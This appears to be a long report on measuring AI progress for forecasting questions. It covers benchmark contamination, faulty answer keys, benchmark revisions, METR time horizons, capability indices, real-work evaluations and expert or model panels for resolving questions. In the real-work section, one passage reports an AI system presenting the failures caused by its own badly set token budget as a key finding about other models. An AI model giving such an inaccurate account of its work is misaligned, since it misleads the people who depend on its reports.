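Contamination lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. A contaminated model usually scores higher on problems that were public before training than on new ones of the same difficulty. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, is a well-known case. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI reported that scores on it increasingly reflect whether a model saw those projects in training. The remedy is to score models only on problems they can't have seen, such as the ones FrontierMath holds back.

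Even if a benchmark's questions never leak, a developer can write thousands of similar exercises and train a model on them. In a January note, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, explains that this is hard to avoid because any task a computer can grade can also serve as a training exercise. A tester who wants scores that don't overstate real-world performance therefore has to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

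When developers optimise for a benchmark, a model's score on it can be higher than its other scores would predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicted each model's results from its general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. The SWE-bench result doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for that test, because the company may have made its models better at programming in general. If the advantage disappears on a second programming benchmark, preferably one that developers don't advertise, it was probably specific to the first. A forecast question can include this check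 by requiring a model to reach the threshold on both benchmarks.

### Wrong answer keys

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 1 in 20 problems had an error, which proved far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A month later, Epoch AI released version 2, which corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed.

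If a third of the problems really were impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been 67%. The 85% threshold that Manifold's traders had argued about since 2024 would have been out of reach on the original problems, which the market's creator had promised to use. A system that scored 50% would have been solving 75% of the sound problems. The true figures were probably less extreme, since some problems may have been flagged by mistake and a model can occasionally match a wrong answer in the key. Even so, traders who considered 10% a pessimistic estimate of the error rate had set it far too low.

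The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts. The revision would therefore have affected a question about which company leads much less than one about the score itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that version 2 "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities", but some of that increase must be correct answers that the old key had marked wrong. Epoch AI has rescored a selection of older models on the new version, which helps separate gains due to the corrected key from gains due to better models.

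Errors in an answer key become apparent when strong models from different developers keep giving the same "wrong" answer, or when scores level off short of 100%. A model that gives the key's mistaken answer is also suspect because it may have seen the key, though it may have made the same mistake independently.

FrontierMath is unusual mainly in how openly its owner dealt with the problem. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality issues in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, although they counted contamination and unbalanced data as well as wrong answers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) discuss eight benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed in October in *The Epoch Brief*. They list one as verified and three as flawed, and there was too little information to judge the other four. The safest forecast question allows corrections, requires the tester to rescore the old record on the corrected problems,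 and has a threshold well below 100%.

### Changed test conditions

The way people run a benchmark changes over the years, even if the problems stay the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) expresses a benchmark result as a function of the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting or agent software, the computing budget, the judge and the date. The gap between two models' results measures the difference between the models only if all the other factors are the same.

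Benchmark scores for older and newer models often come from different test conditions. OpenAI's launch chart compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, with scores from older models that MindStudio describes as tested under less favourable conditions. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people compare the results with a professional's, has the same problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newer models also ran with stronger agent software, which accounts for part of the sixfold rise.

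Rerunning an old model whenever the test conditions change takes little effort and separates the effect of the new conditions from that of a newer model. If an agent that used to complete 2.5% of the projects now completes 5%, the new software accounts for a doubling, and only the remaining threefold rise comes from the newer model.

### Revised versions

METR's *time horizon* is probably the most quoted measure of AI progress, and it has already been through one major revision. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model:

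probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (the 50% time horizon), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which METR (2026) writes as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For a model with h = 5 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, or 75 minutes.

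In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon benchmark with version 1.1, which has more long tasks and uses different testing software. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. If a forecasting question had asked whether any model would reach five hours by the end of 2025, the answer based on this model would have been no under the old version and yes under the new one. In March, METR also found that it had been fitting the curves with an unintended penalty term, and correcting this changed the published horizons without any new tests.

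A shift of half an hour is easy to allow for, but a change in the rate of growth is more awkward. Costa tests for it with a linking equation:

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score) + error

This β is unrelated to METR's. For time horizons, g is the base-2 logarithm, so one unit is one doubling. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, 2^α, and the doubling time doesn't change. If β is greater than 1, the new scale is stretched, so the same models appear to have improved faster.

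Costa estimates a β of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390) from the seven models measured on both versions. At that estimate, four doublings on the old scale (16-fold growth) become 4.8 doublings on the new one (about 28-fold growth).

| Growth on version 1.0 | On version 1.1, if β = 1.021 | If β = 1.206 | If β = 1.390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 2.6 times |
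| 16 times | 17 times | 28 times | 47 times |
| 256 times | 288 times | 802 times | 2,226 times |

The revision hardly matters at the lower end of the interval, but at the upper end it nearly triples the progress from four doublings. METR's figures fit the central estimate fairly well. For models since 2023, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days on version 1.1 and 165 days on version 1.0, or 1.26 times as long. For the whole period since 2019, it gives 196 days on both versions, but the new trend's three earliest points come from the old one.

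Readers can easily mistake such a revision for news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on the release, compared the old estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year with a new estimate of tenfold and treated the change as a reason to expect AGI sooner, but some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Comparisons between models can be misread in the same way. In September, many articles repeated that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an independent index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) traced those scores to an outdated version of the index. Both models scored 53 on the current version.

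A forecast question on a measure like this should specify the version and what happens when that version is discontinued. The simplest rule is to convert the threshold to the new version using models scored on both. This requires someone to have kept testing models on the old version for a while, which is worth checking before the question opens.

### Loss of interest

Running a benchmark costs money, so once one is nearly saturated or out of fashion, developers report results on others and independent testers spend their budgets elsewhere. Its leaderboard then lacks the newest models. Akhtar and colleagues ran into this problem constantly and had to choose among leaderboards that were out of date or disagreed.

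Even popular measures can miss new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay measurements after a model's release, or lead METR to skip the release entirely. A question about time horizons may then resolve as no because nobody measured the model that would have made it resolve as yes. In the terms of the first section, the indicator has lost sensitivity for reasons unrelated to AI. The specimen question is therefore annulled if no recent model has a qualifying run. A better solution, for anyone with the money, is to commission the test.

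### How thin the record is

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public data, but the data couldn't support a forecast, so Costa audited them instead. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 (27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections.

One popular way to forecast a capability is to relate it to *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and then ask when developers will have enough. This requires systems with public figures for both capability and training compute. Training compute is available for all 35 open systems but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. METR has horizons for 26 systems, all of them closed, and training compute is available for only seven of those.

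Seven points are few for a trend line, and they are also a poor sample. Every closed system from 2026 in the audit lacks a public estimate of its compute, so the overlap consists of older models. A forecaster can't treat the missing values as random, because companies choose what to disclose.

The record also depends heavily on one source. Costa counts 71 substantive measurements, and 52 of them (73%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. The record is equivalent to having 1.85 equally important sources, by a standard measure of concentration. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative in some way, all 52 measurements share the error.

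The figure of 52 probably overstates the imbalance, because the audit seems to count every model twice. METR has a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of its 26 systems, which adds up to exactly 52 readings. With one reading per model, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%. But two readings from the same fitted curve are hardly separate evidence, which strengthens Costa's point that the record contains less independent information than its length suggests.

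Costa acknowledges the audit's limits. The 62 systems were selected partly for the analysis that failed, so the percentages describe this collection and not AI evaluation in general. Developers may hold much fuller data privately. The links between versions rest on only seven systems for METR's benchmark and six for the academic knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Samples this small have an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if it differs from 1 by about 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take roughly 31 systems for METR and 23 for MMLU, assuming the same noise and spread. The true slope could be larger than 1.206, because the fit treats the old scores as exact and noise in those scores tends to flatten the slope. It could also be smaller, because small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

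The result of the MMLU comparison also depends on the scale used for the scores. In log-odds, the slope is 0.976, and the successor looks like the same test made harder. The slope is 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the percentages. Log-odds are a sensible choice for scores that run from 0 to 100%, but the six data points can't establish that they are the right one.

Costa concludes that people should keep forecasting but publish the full measurement setup along with the date: the target, the benchmark's version and how it links to the previous version, the software and budget, the data connecting the predictor to the outcome, how much the sources depend on one another, and a test of the method on past data. Few published forecasts of AI progress include all of this.

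### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, offer a way around short-lived benchmarks, which is to stitch them together. Their model extends the log-odds formula of the previous section:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method relies on different models being tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If one model is tested on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and another on the intermediate one and a new one, the intermediate benchmark connects the other two. A computer can find the values of C, D and a that best fit 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale.

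This answers part of Costa's complaint well, since each link can draw on many more than seven models. The scale also agrees with METR's time horizons, which went into it only indirectly, if at all. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data.

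Stitching benchmarks together doesn't fix their individual flaws, however. Wrong answer keys and unrealistic tasks carry over into the combined scale. The newest benchmarks tend to look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. The agreement with time horizons also relies on METR, the source Costa found the record so dependent on.

The method is also fairly prone to false alarms about sudden acceleration. In simulations of perfectly steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This is a specificity of 0.62, about the same as that of the loose indicator in the first section.

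Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a model's score on it can change after it is first published. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported a score of 164 for Fable 5.1. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported 166 for the same model, presumably because Epoch AI had added results and refitted the scale. A question with a threshold of 165 would have resolved differently for Fable 5.1 depending on the week. Question writers should therefore specify the date on which to read the index, or set the threshold as a lead over a named older model, which a refit is less likely to change.

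A single overall index also hides differences between domains. Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. For a milestone in programming, the overall index therefore ranks the wrong model first.

### METR's own caution

METR's January note, written by a main contributor to the original work, claims less precision for time horizons than most people who quote them do. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval is wide because the original suite had only about 170 tasks, and too few of them were longer than two hours. This is another case of saturation, which appears as growing error bars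 because a time horizon has no maximum score.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the measure for relying on unrealistic tasks and a 50% success threshold, and METR concedes much of this. Some work is worth handing to an AI system only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the model with h = 5 hours and β = 1, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about six minutes. But that number would be a guess, because the curve has too few parameters to fit the top end separately, and measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very varied tasks of each length. If 2%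 of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

METR still defends the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months. Horizons span several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two in any one of them makes little difference to the slope. The data can barely resolve a forecasting question such as "Will the horizon double again by next December?" and cannot resolve "Will this model beat that one by 10%?" A tenfold rise is a much safer target, provided that the benchmark version stays the same or somebody links the old and new versions.

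### Checking against real work

Even without these failures, a benchmark might measure something other than the milestone. Researchers call this a question of *validity*, which can be examined directly by comparing benchmark scores with the work they are supposed to represent.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November study that tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The results were graded by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the six models met it, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

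An earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), shows how strict that standard is. A model's score was the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its output met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. The leading models of October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and a person would have had to revise or reject everything they submitted. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A benchmark would be unlikely to catch this kind of mistake, because benchmark problems usually come with the experiment already designed.

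A test this small can show that models fall short more reliably than it can rank them. The October round had 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference would be about 9 points, so even a 15-point lead could be due to chance. The tasks also come from a single employer with its own house style. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. It put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Rankings therefore depend partly on the kind of work.

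The more secure result is that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both failed. Suppose the milestone is that AI can do a research analyst's tasks without supervision, and the indicator is a score of 165 on the index. AI has reached that score, but on Epoch AI's own evidence the milestone is still some way off. Benchmarks made from professional tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index, and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

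An evaluation that grades real work can also stop measuring the milestone if it drops tasks once AI masters them. After Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable basic charts on most first attempts, Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Removing such tasks is reasonable for a test meant to find what AI still can't do, but it would be a mistake for a forecasting question, because the average over the remaining tasks can stay below 100% for years while AI masters one task after another. The question should fix the list of tasks at the start and keep counting those that AI has mastered.

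## Letting an expert panel decide whether the milestone was reached

Epoch AI had people read and judge the leading models' work, and found that the models fell short of its employees. A forecasting question can use the same kind of judgement by naming an expert panel to resolve it. Forecasters predict the panel's verdict, and after the deadline the panel looks at what AI systems have done and votes.

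Using an expert panel is slower and more expensive than reading a leaderboard. It is worth doing mainly when AI could reach the milestone without anyone running a test, or when people are likely to disagree about what a word in the question covers.

### The Othello problem

In 2019, Terraform and Goldhaber made such a panel part of their infrastructure for AI forecasting. Their AI Forecasting Resolution Council was a group of researchers with technical expertise in AI who offered to resolve questions for any forecasting project. They explained the need for it with a hypothetical forecast, made in 2000, that by 2020 a program would play Othello better than any human after learning only by playing against itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, made it very plausible that the forecaster was right about the technology. Strictly speaking, the forecast would still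 fail because, as far as Terraform and Goldhaber knew, nobody had bothered to build the Othello program.

To answer the original question literally, forecasters have to consider who will want to work on Othello, which has little to do with progress in AI. The proposed remedy was to ask whether, given the technology of 2020 and a fixed budget, it would seem more than 95% certain that a team could build the program if it tried. No leaderboard can show this, but people who build such systems can give an informed opinion. The same rewording would have fixed the Angry Birds question, whose answer depended on whether a good team would enter the competition.

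However, a judge who is 90% sure that a team would succeed has to vote no, so the 95% bar reduces false positives but misses more milestones that have been reached. The verdict is also hard to check, since the only test is to build the program, and anyone willing to pay for that doesn't need a panel. An organiser with many such questions could build a few randomly chosen systems to estimate how often the judges were right.

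The council was also meant to compare results across tests. If researchers moved on to a new version of the video game Dota 2, judges could decide whether a win there was as impressive as the one OpenAI's system had achieved on the old version. Costa's linking equation makes such comparisons with data, but it needs several systems measured on both tests, while a panel can manage with one system on each test. Other questions depended on how to interpret a loose phrase. One was how many hints programmers could give a game-playing system before it no longer learned "from first principles". The owner of a benchmark has to decide that in advance, but a panel can wait to see which hints people use.

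### What became of the council

The organisers planned for at least five members from a range of organisations. Each would spend about an hour reviewing a batch of questions and two more hours settling the answers, plus some overhead. A simple majority would decide, and members would not have to give reasons. Not requiring reasons fits poorly with the plan to publish the verdicts as a guide to later cases, because a bare yes or no gives the next panel very little guidance. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council's request form had a sounder rule, which required clients to submit the exact wording the judges would see and to show forecasters the same wording.

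The council seems to have become inactive. Its request form was still online in late 2025, but an alert box on it contained only the dummy text "Lorem ipsum". In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a list called *AI safety forecasting questions*. Many of the questions were to be resolved by the best estimate of a "resolution council". The list describes this council as one that somebody might set up, and says it would have to be "willing to go through the effort".

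Judging some questions could take a panel considerable effort. One question on the list concerns the year in which AI will have generated at least 15% of the designs patented in the United States. Judges would have to find out how inventors arrived at thousands of patented designs. Another needs an estimate of the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models from 2024 to 2040, which China will probably not disclose. For some questions, a panel would add nothing. Judges wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about how much risk of extinction comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. A panel is useful only if the evidence will be available by the time it votes.

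Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority over a single question, if that question might rank in the top 1% by impact. Normally only its administrators resolve questions, and Metaculus rejects most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes. Administrators can resolve a question as *ambiguous* if nobody can establish what happened, or *annul* it if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. A panel should have the same options, or it will have to answer yes or no even when neither is justified.

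### Forecasting the verdict

On a panel question, forecasters predict the panel, and they predict AI only indirectly. If q is the probability that AI reaches the milestone, the probability of a yes verdict is

q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the milestone has a 40% chance of being reached, and the panel has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Then the right forecast that the panel will declare it reached is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, or 38%. This is close to 40% only because the panel's misses (8 percentage points) and false alarms (6 points) nearly cancel. A forecaster who is certain that AI will reach the milestone should enter 80%, and one who is certain that it won't should enter 10%.

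The gap is much wider for an unlikely milestone. If the milestone has a 5% chance of being reached, the same panel says yes 13.5% of the time. About 70% of those verdicts are false alarms, so the forecast probability of a yes comes mostly from the panel's mistakes.

Readers who want the forecaster's view of AI can run the formula backwards:

q = (forecast − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

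A forecast of 38% gives (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70, which is 40% again. But this works only if the reader and the forecaster assume the same error rates for the panel. A reader who sees the 13.5% forecast and thinks the panel's specificity is 0.95 will infer an 11% chance of the milestone, more than double what the forecaster believes.

### A panel of one

Some questions rely on one person's opinion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance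 and AI experts 9%. Hadshar adds their forecasts for later dates: 20.5% and 46% by 2050, and about 75% and 87% by 2100, though only five AI experts answered.

Having Bostrom as the only judge costs less than a panel and avoids split votes, and forecasters can study what he has written. But there are no other judges to outvote him when he is wrong. A question that runs to 2100 also needs someone to replace him, since he was born in 1973.

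After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. Superforecasters said 13% and AI experts 20%, both lower than the same groups' forecasts that Bostrom would affirm its arrival by 2050. If AGI has at most a 13% chance of arriving by 2050, the superforecasters' 20.5% forecast for Bostrom implies that he would affirm it in at least 9% of the futures without AGI. The comparison is rough because 78 superforecasters answered the later survey and only about 30 answered the Bostrom question. The difference in definitions probably matters more. In the survey, AI had to be cheap and fully able to replace human labour, or to transform the world just as profoundly, and Bostrom may well apply a looser standard.

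A market on Manifold, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, used its author as the only judge for a question like the one about Othello. If no AI system had beaten the community by the deadline, and no late test had shown that AI fell short, the market would resolve to the author's probability that one engineer could have got an existing system to beat the community in four months. The author promised not to trade.

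If a market resolves to a probability, the judge doesn't have to sound certain, but the price is harder to interpret. At one point the market stood at 47%. Traders may have expected the author to answer "47%", but the price fits equally well if they expected either 0% or 100% and thought the two about equally likely.

### How LEAP's 23% went wrong

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all jobs of up to five days, and in the "rapid" scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. The descriptions also cover research, novels, songs, self-driving cars and household robots. The institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario as the best match,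 and it plans to poll the panel in December 2030 to find out.

When Tetlock and Karger first published the results, they wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario. But the institute had asked the experts to predict the share of votes that scenario would get, not its probability.

The blogger titotal, following up a point another forum user had raised, showed that the institute had confused three questions. It had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", but a footnote described the answers as the probability that the panel would choose it, and the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress itself.

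Even a careful forecaster would give these questions different answers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" is then 20%, but the expected share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%. The best answer to the institute's question is 29% if the penalty is the squared error, but the median, 15%, if the penalty is the absolute error.

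A reader can't work back from the published figure either. All of these beliefs would lead a forecaster to predict a 23% share:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 15% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The figure also does not mean that 23% of the experts expect rapid progress. It is easy to confuse with another LEAP result, that 23% of experts had a median forecast of AI scoring at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030.

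The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP's panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording couldn't correct the answers of respondents who had misread the question. The question runs to more than three pages, mostly taken up by the scenarios, and some respondents had probably lost sight of its first sentence by the end. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

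In its defence, the institute pointed out that it can score a predicted share in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Asking about colleagues also separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what the rest of the panel will say. Those are good reasons to ask about the panel, but most readers wanted to know what the experts themselves believed. titotal suggested asking for that too, along with the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer and the share that would choose it if progress really were rapid. The extra answers would help readers infer each expert's belief about AI from their forecast of the panel, and seem well worth a few more minutes of the expert's time.

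A later LEAP question avoids the ambiguity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than 50% of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. The 80% can only be a probability, because the panel either passes the threshold or doesn't.

Even so, the institute's headline presents this as a forecast of AGI itself, with 2050 as the median year. It again leaves out the panel, and it also leaves out that 2050 is the median only if the panel eventually agrees. After allowing for the 20% chance that it never does, the probability of agreement would reach 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

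### How many judges

A panel can be much more reliable than its members if they err independently. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time. The chance that at least five are right is the sum of C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of nine. This comes to 90%.

Real judges read the same announcements and often trained in the same departments, so they tend to be wrong about the same cases. The table compares independent judges with judges who share errors in one of two ways. In all three scenarios, each judge is right 70% of the time overall. In the first scenario with shared errors, the judges all adopt a single opinion in half of the cases, perhaps that of a famous colleague, and this opinion is right 70% of the time. In the second, one case in five is misleading, and each judge is right only 30% of the time on those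 cases and 80% on the rest.

| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | One shared opinion in half of cases | One misleading case in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% | 80% |

Either kind of shared error cuts the gain from nine judges in half. If the judges shared one opinion in every case, nine would do no better than one, who is right 70% of the time. Misleading cases are especially hard to overcome by adding judges. A panel of 25 gets nearly all of the ordinary cases right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy stays at 80% however many judges join.

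Panels judging capability milestones will probably see many misleading cases. A polished demonstration can impress every judge, and a real advance can look too odd for any of them to recognise. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore look for judges who are likely to make different mistakes before adding more judges.

### How many votes for a yes

Panels usually decide by simple majority, but an organiser can require a larger one. The next table assumes nine independent judges, each of whom is right 70% of the time whether or not the milestone was reached. As before, the milestone has a 40% chance of being reached.

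| Votes needed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right forecast of a yes | Belief in the milestone after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 55% | 71% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 42% | 86% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 31% | 95% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.46 | 0.996 | 19% | 99% |

The forecaster's opinion of AI is the same in every row, but the right forecast falls from 55% to 19%. Anyone who publishes a forecast of a panel's verdict should therefore publish the voting rule with it.

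Requiring five or six votes out of nine seems sensible for most purposes. Requiring seven would suit an organiser who has to be almost certain before acting on a yes, but it misses more than half of the milestones that were actually reached. For a dangerous capability, four votes might be enough.

### Choosing and briefing the judges

Specialists are the natural choice to judge a technical claim. The five mathematicians who would resolve LEAP's Millennium question could follow a proof, but in a small field they probably know one another and may share opinions about which results matter. Judges from neighbouring fields reduce that risk. It also helps if everyone votes before any discussion and without seeing the forecasts.

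No judge should have a stake in the answer. Metaculus doesn't let the person who wrote a question resolve it. LEAP is inconsistent: if the data for its questions on self-driving taxis or AI-discovered drugs prove inadequate, the institute will consult experts from outside the panel, but on the scenario question, the people who made the forecasts may also vote on the outcome. This hardly matters with 339 experts, since one vote moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points, but on a panel of five, one judge who had also made a forecast could change the result.

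The statement that judges vote on should be worded as carefully as the question that forecasters answer. LEAP's mathematicians vote on a single statement that combines three conditions, and the majority decides. Suppose that, of five judges, one doubts that the AI-assisted part of the proof is original, a second doubts that it is important, and a third doubts that it needed AI, while the other two accept all three conditions. Each condition has the support of four judges, but only two agree with the whole statement, so the verdict is no. If the judges had voted on each condition separately, the verdict would have been yes. Neither procedure is obviously wrong, but forecasters need to know which one applies.

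LEAP's scenarios combine far more than three conditions. AI is already far better at research-level mathematics than at household tasks such as making coffee. A panellist who finds the same unevenness in 2030 will have to decide how to weigh household robotics against mathematics, with only the instruction to choose the best match "in sum". Separate votes on research, software and robotics would be easier to forecast and interpret.

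Judges also need one fixed standard. The 2026 question about AGI requires an AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead refers to "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". AI could meet one definition years before the other. The institute did fix the date of the comparison, measuring AI against professionals as they were in 2025. Without a fixed date, judges who had spent years working alongside better AI might expect more of it without noticing.

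### Replacing them

Experts chosen to judge a long-running question may be unavailable when it resolves. Metaculus may pick a suitable replacement for a missing council member, which is flexible but means forecasters can't know in advance who it will be. For the scenario question, LEAP instead specifies the mix of experts: 40% computer science, 35% policy, 15% industry and 10% economics. If the panel has changed significantly by 2030 or no longer exists, the institute will recruit a new one with those proportions.

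Even this leaves room for argument. In its second survey, the institute described the same panel as 30% computer science and 20% economics. For a question on AI's cognitive limitations, it would try reweighting the answers before recruiting anyone. The institute planned LEAP's monthly surveys only through 2028, so a question about what its panellists will agree on before 2100 is about a panel that nobody has chosen yet. For a panel of five or nine people, naming two or three substitutes at the start is simpler.

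Before the question opens, the organiser can also give the judges a dozen old cases with known answers, such as past announcements that held up and others that didn't. The verdicts would expose a judge who says yes to everything, though a dozen are too few to measure sensitivity or specificity precisely. Publishing them would also let forecasters use rough estimates in the formula instead of guesses.

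### Language models as resolvers

Experts are too expensive for resolving large numbers of routine questions, so the company FutureSearch tried using language models instead. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question on the web. If they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 served as tiebreaker.

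The system resolved 1,499 questions. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of them by hand and found four errors: a yes that should have been a no, a no that should have been a yes, and two questions that the system should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

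This is a good result for routine questions, but it doesn't carry over to questions that need a panel. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 candidate questions, mostly about current affairs, and kept only those that AI checkers rated "great" for clarity and almost certain to be resolvable by an agent. A question about what a team could have built would presumably have failed those checks.

The models also shared errors. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on about 100. All three tended to accept search snippets without checking the source. They would have annulled no questions on their own, and all five annulments came from Opus. But Opus was given only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so it could not catch a mistake that all three made. Using models from different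 developers from the start would probably catch more of these mistakes.

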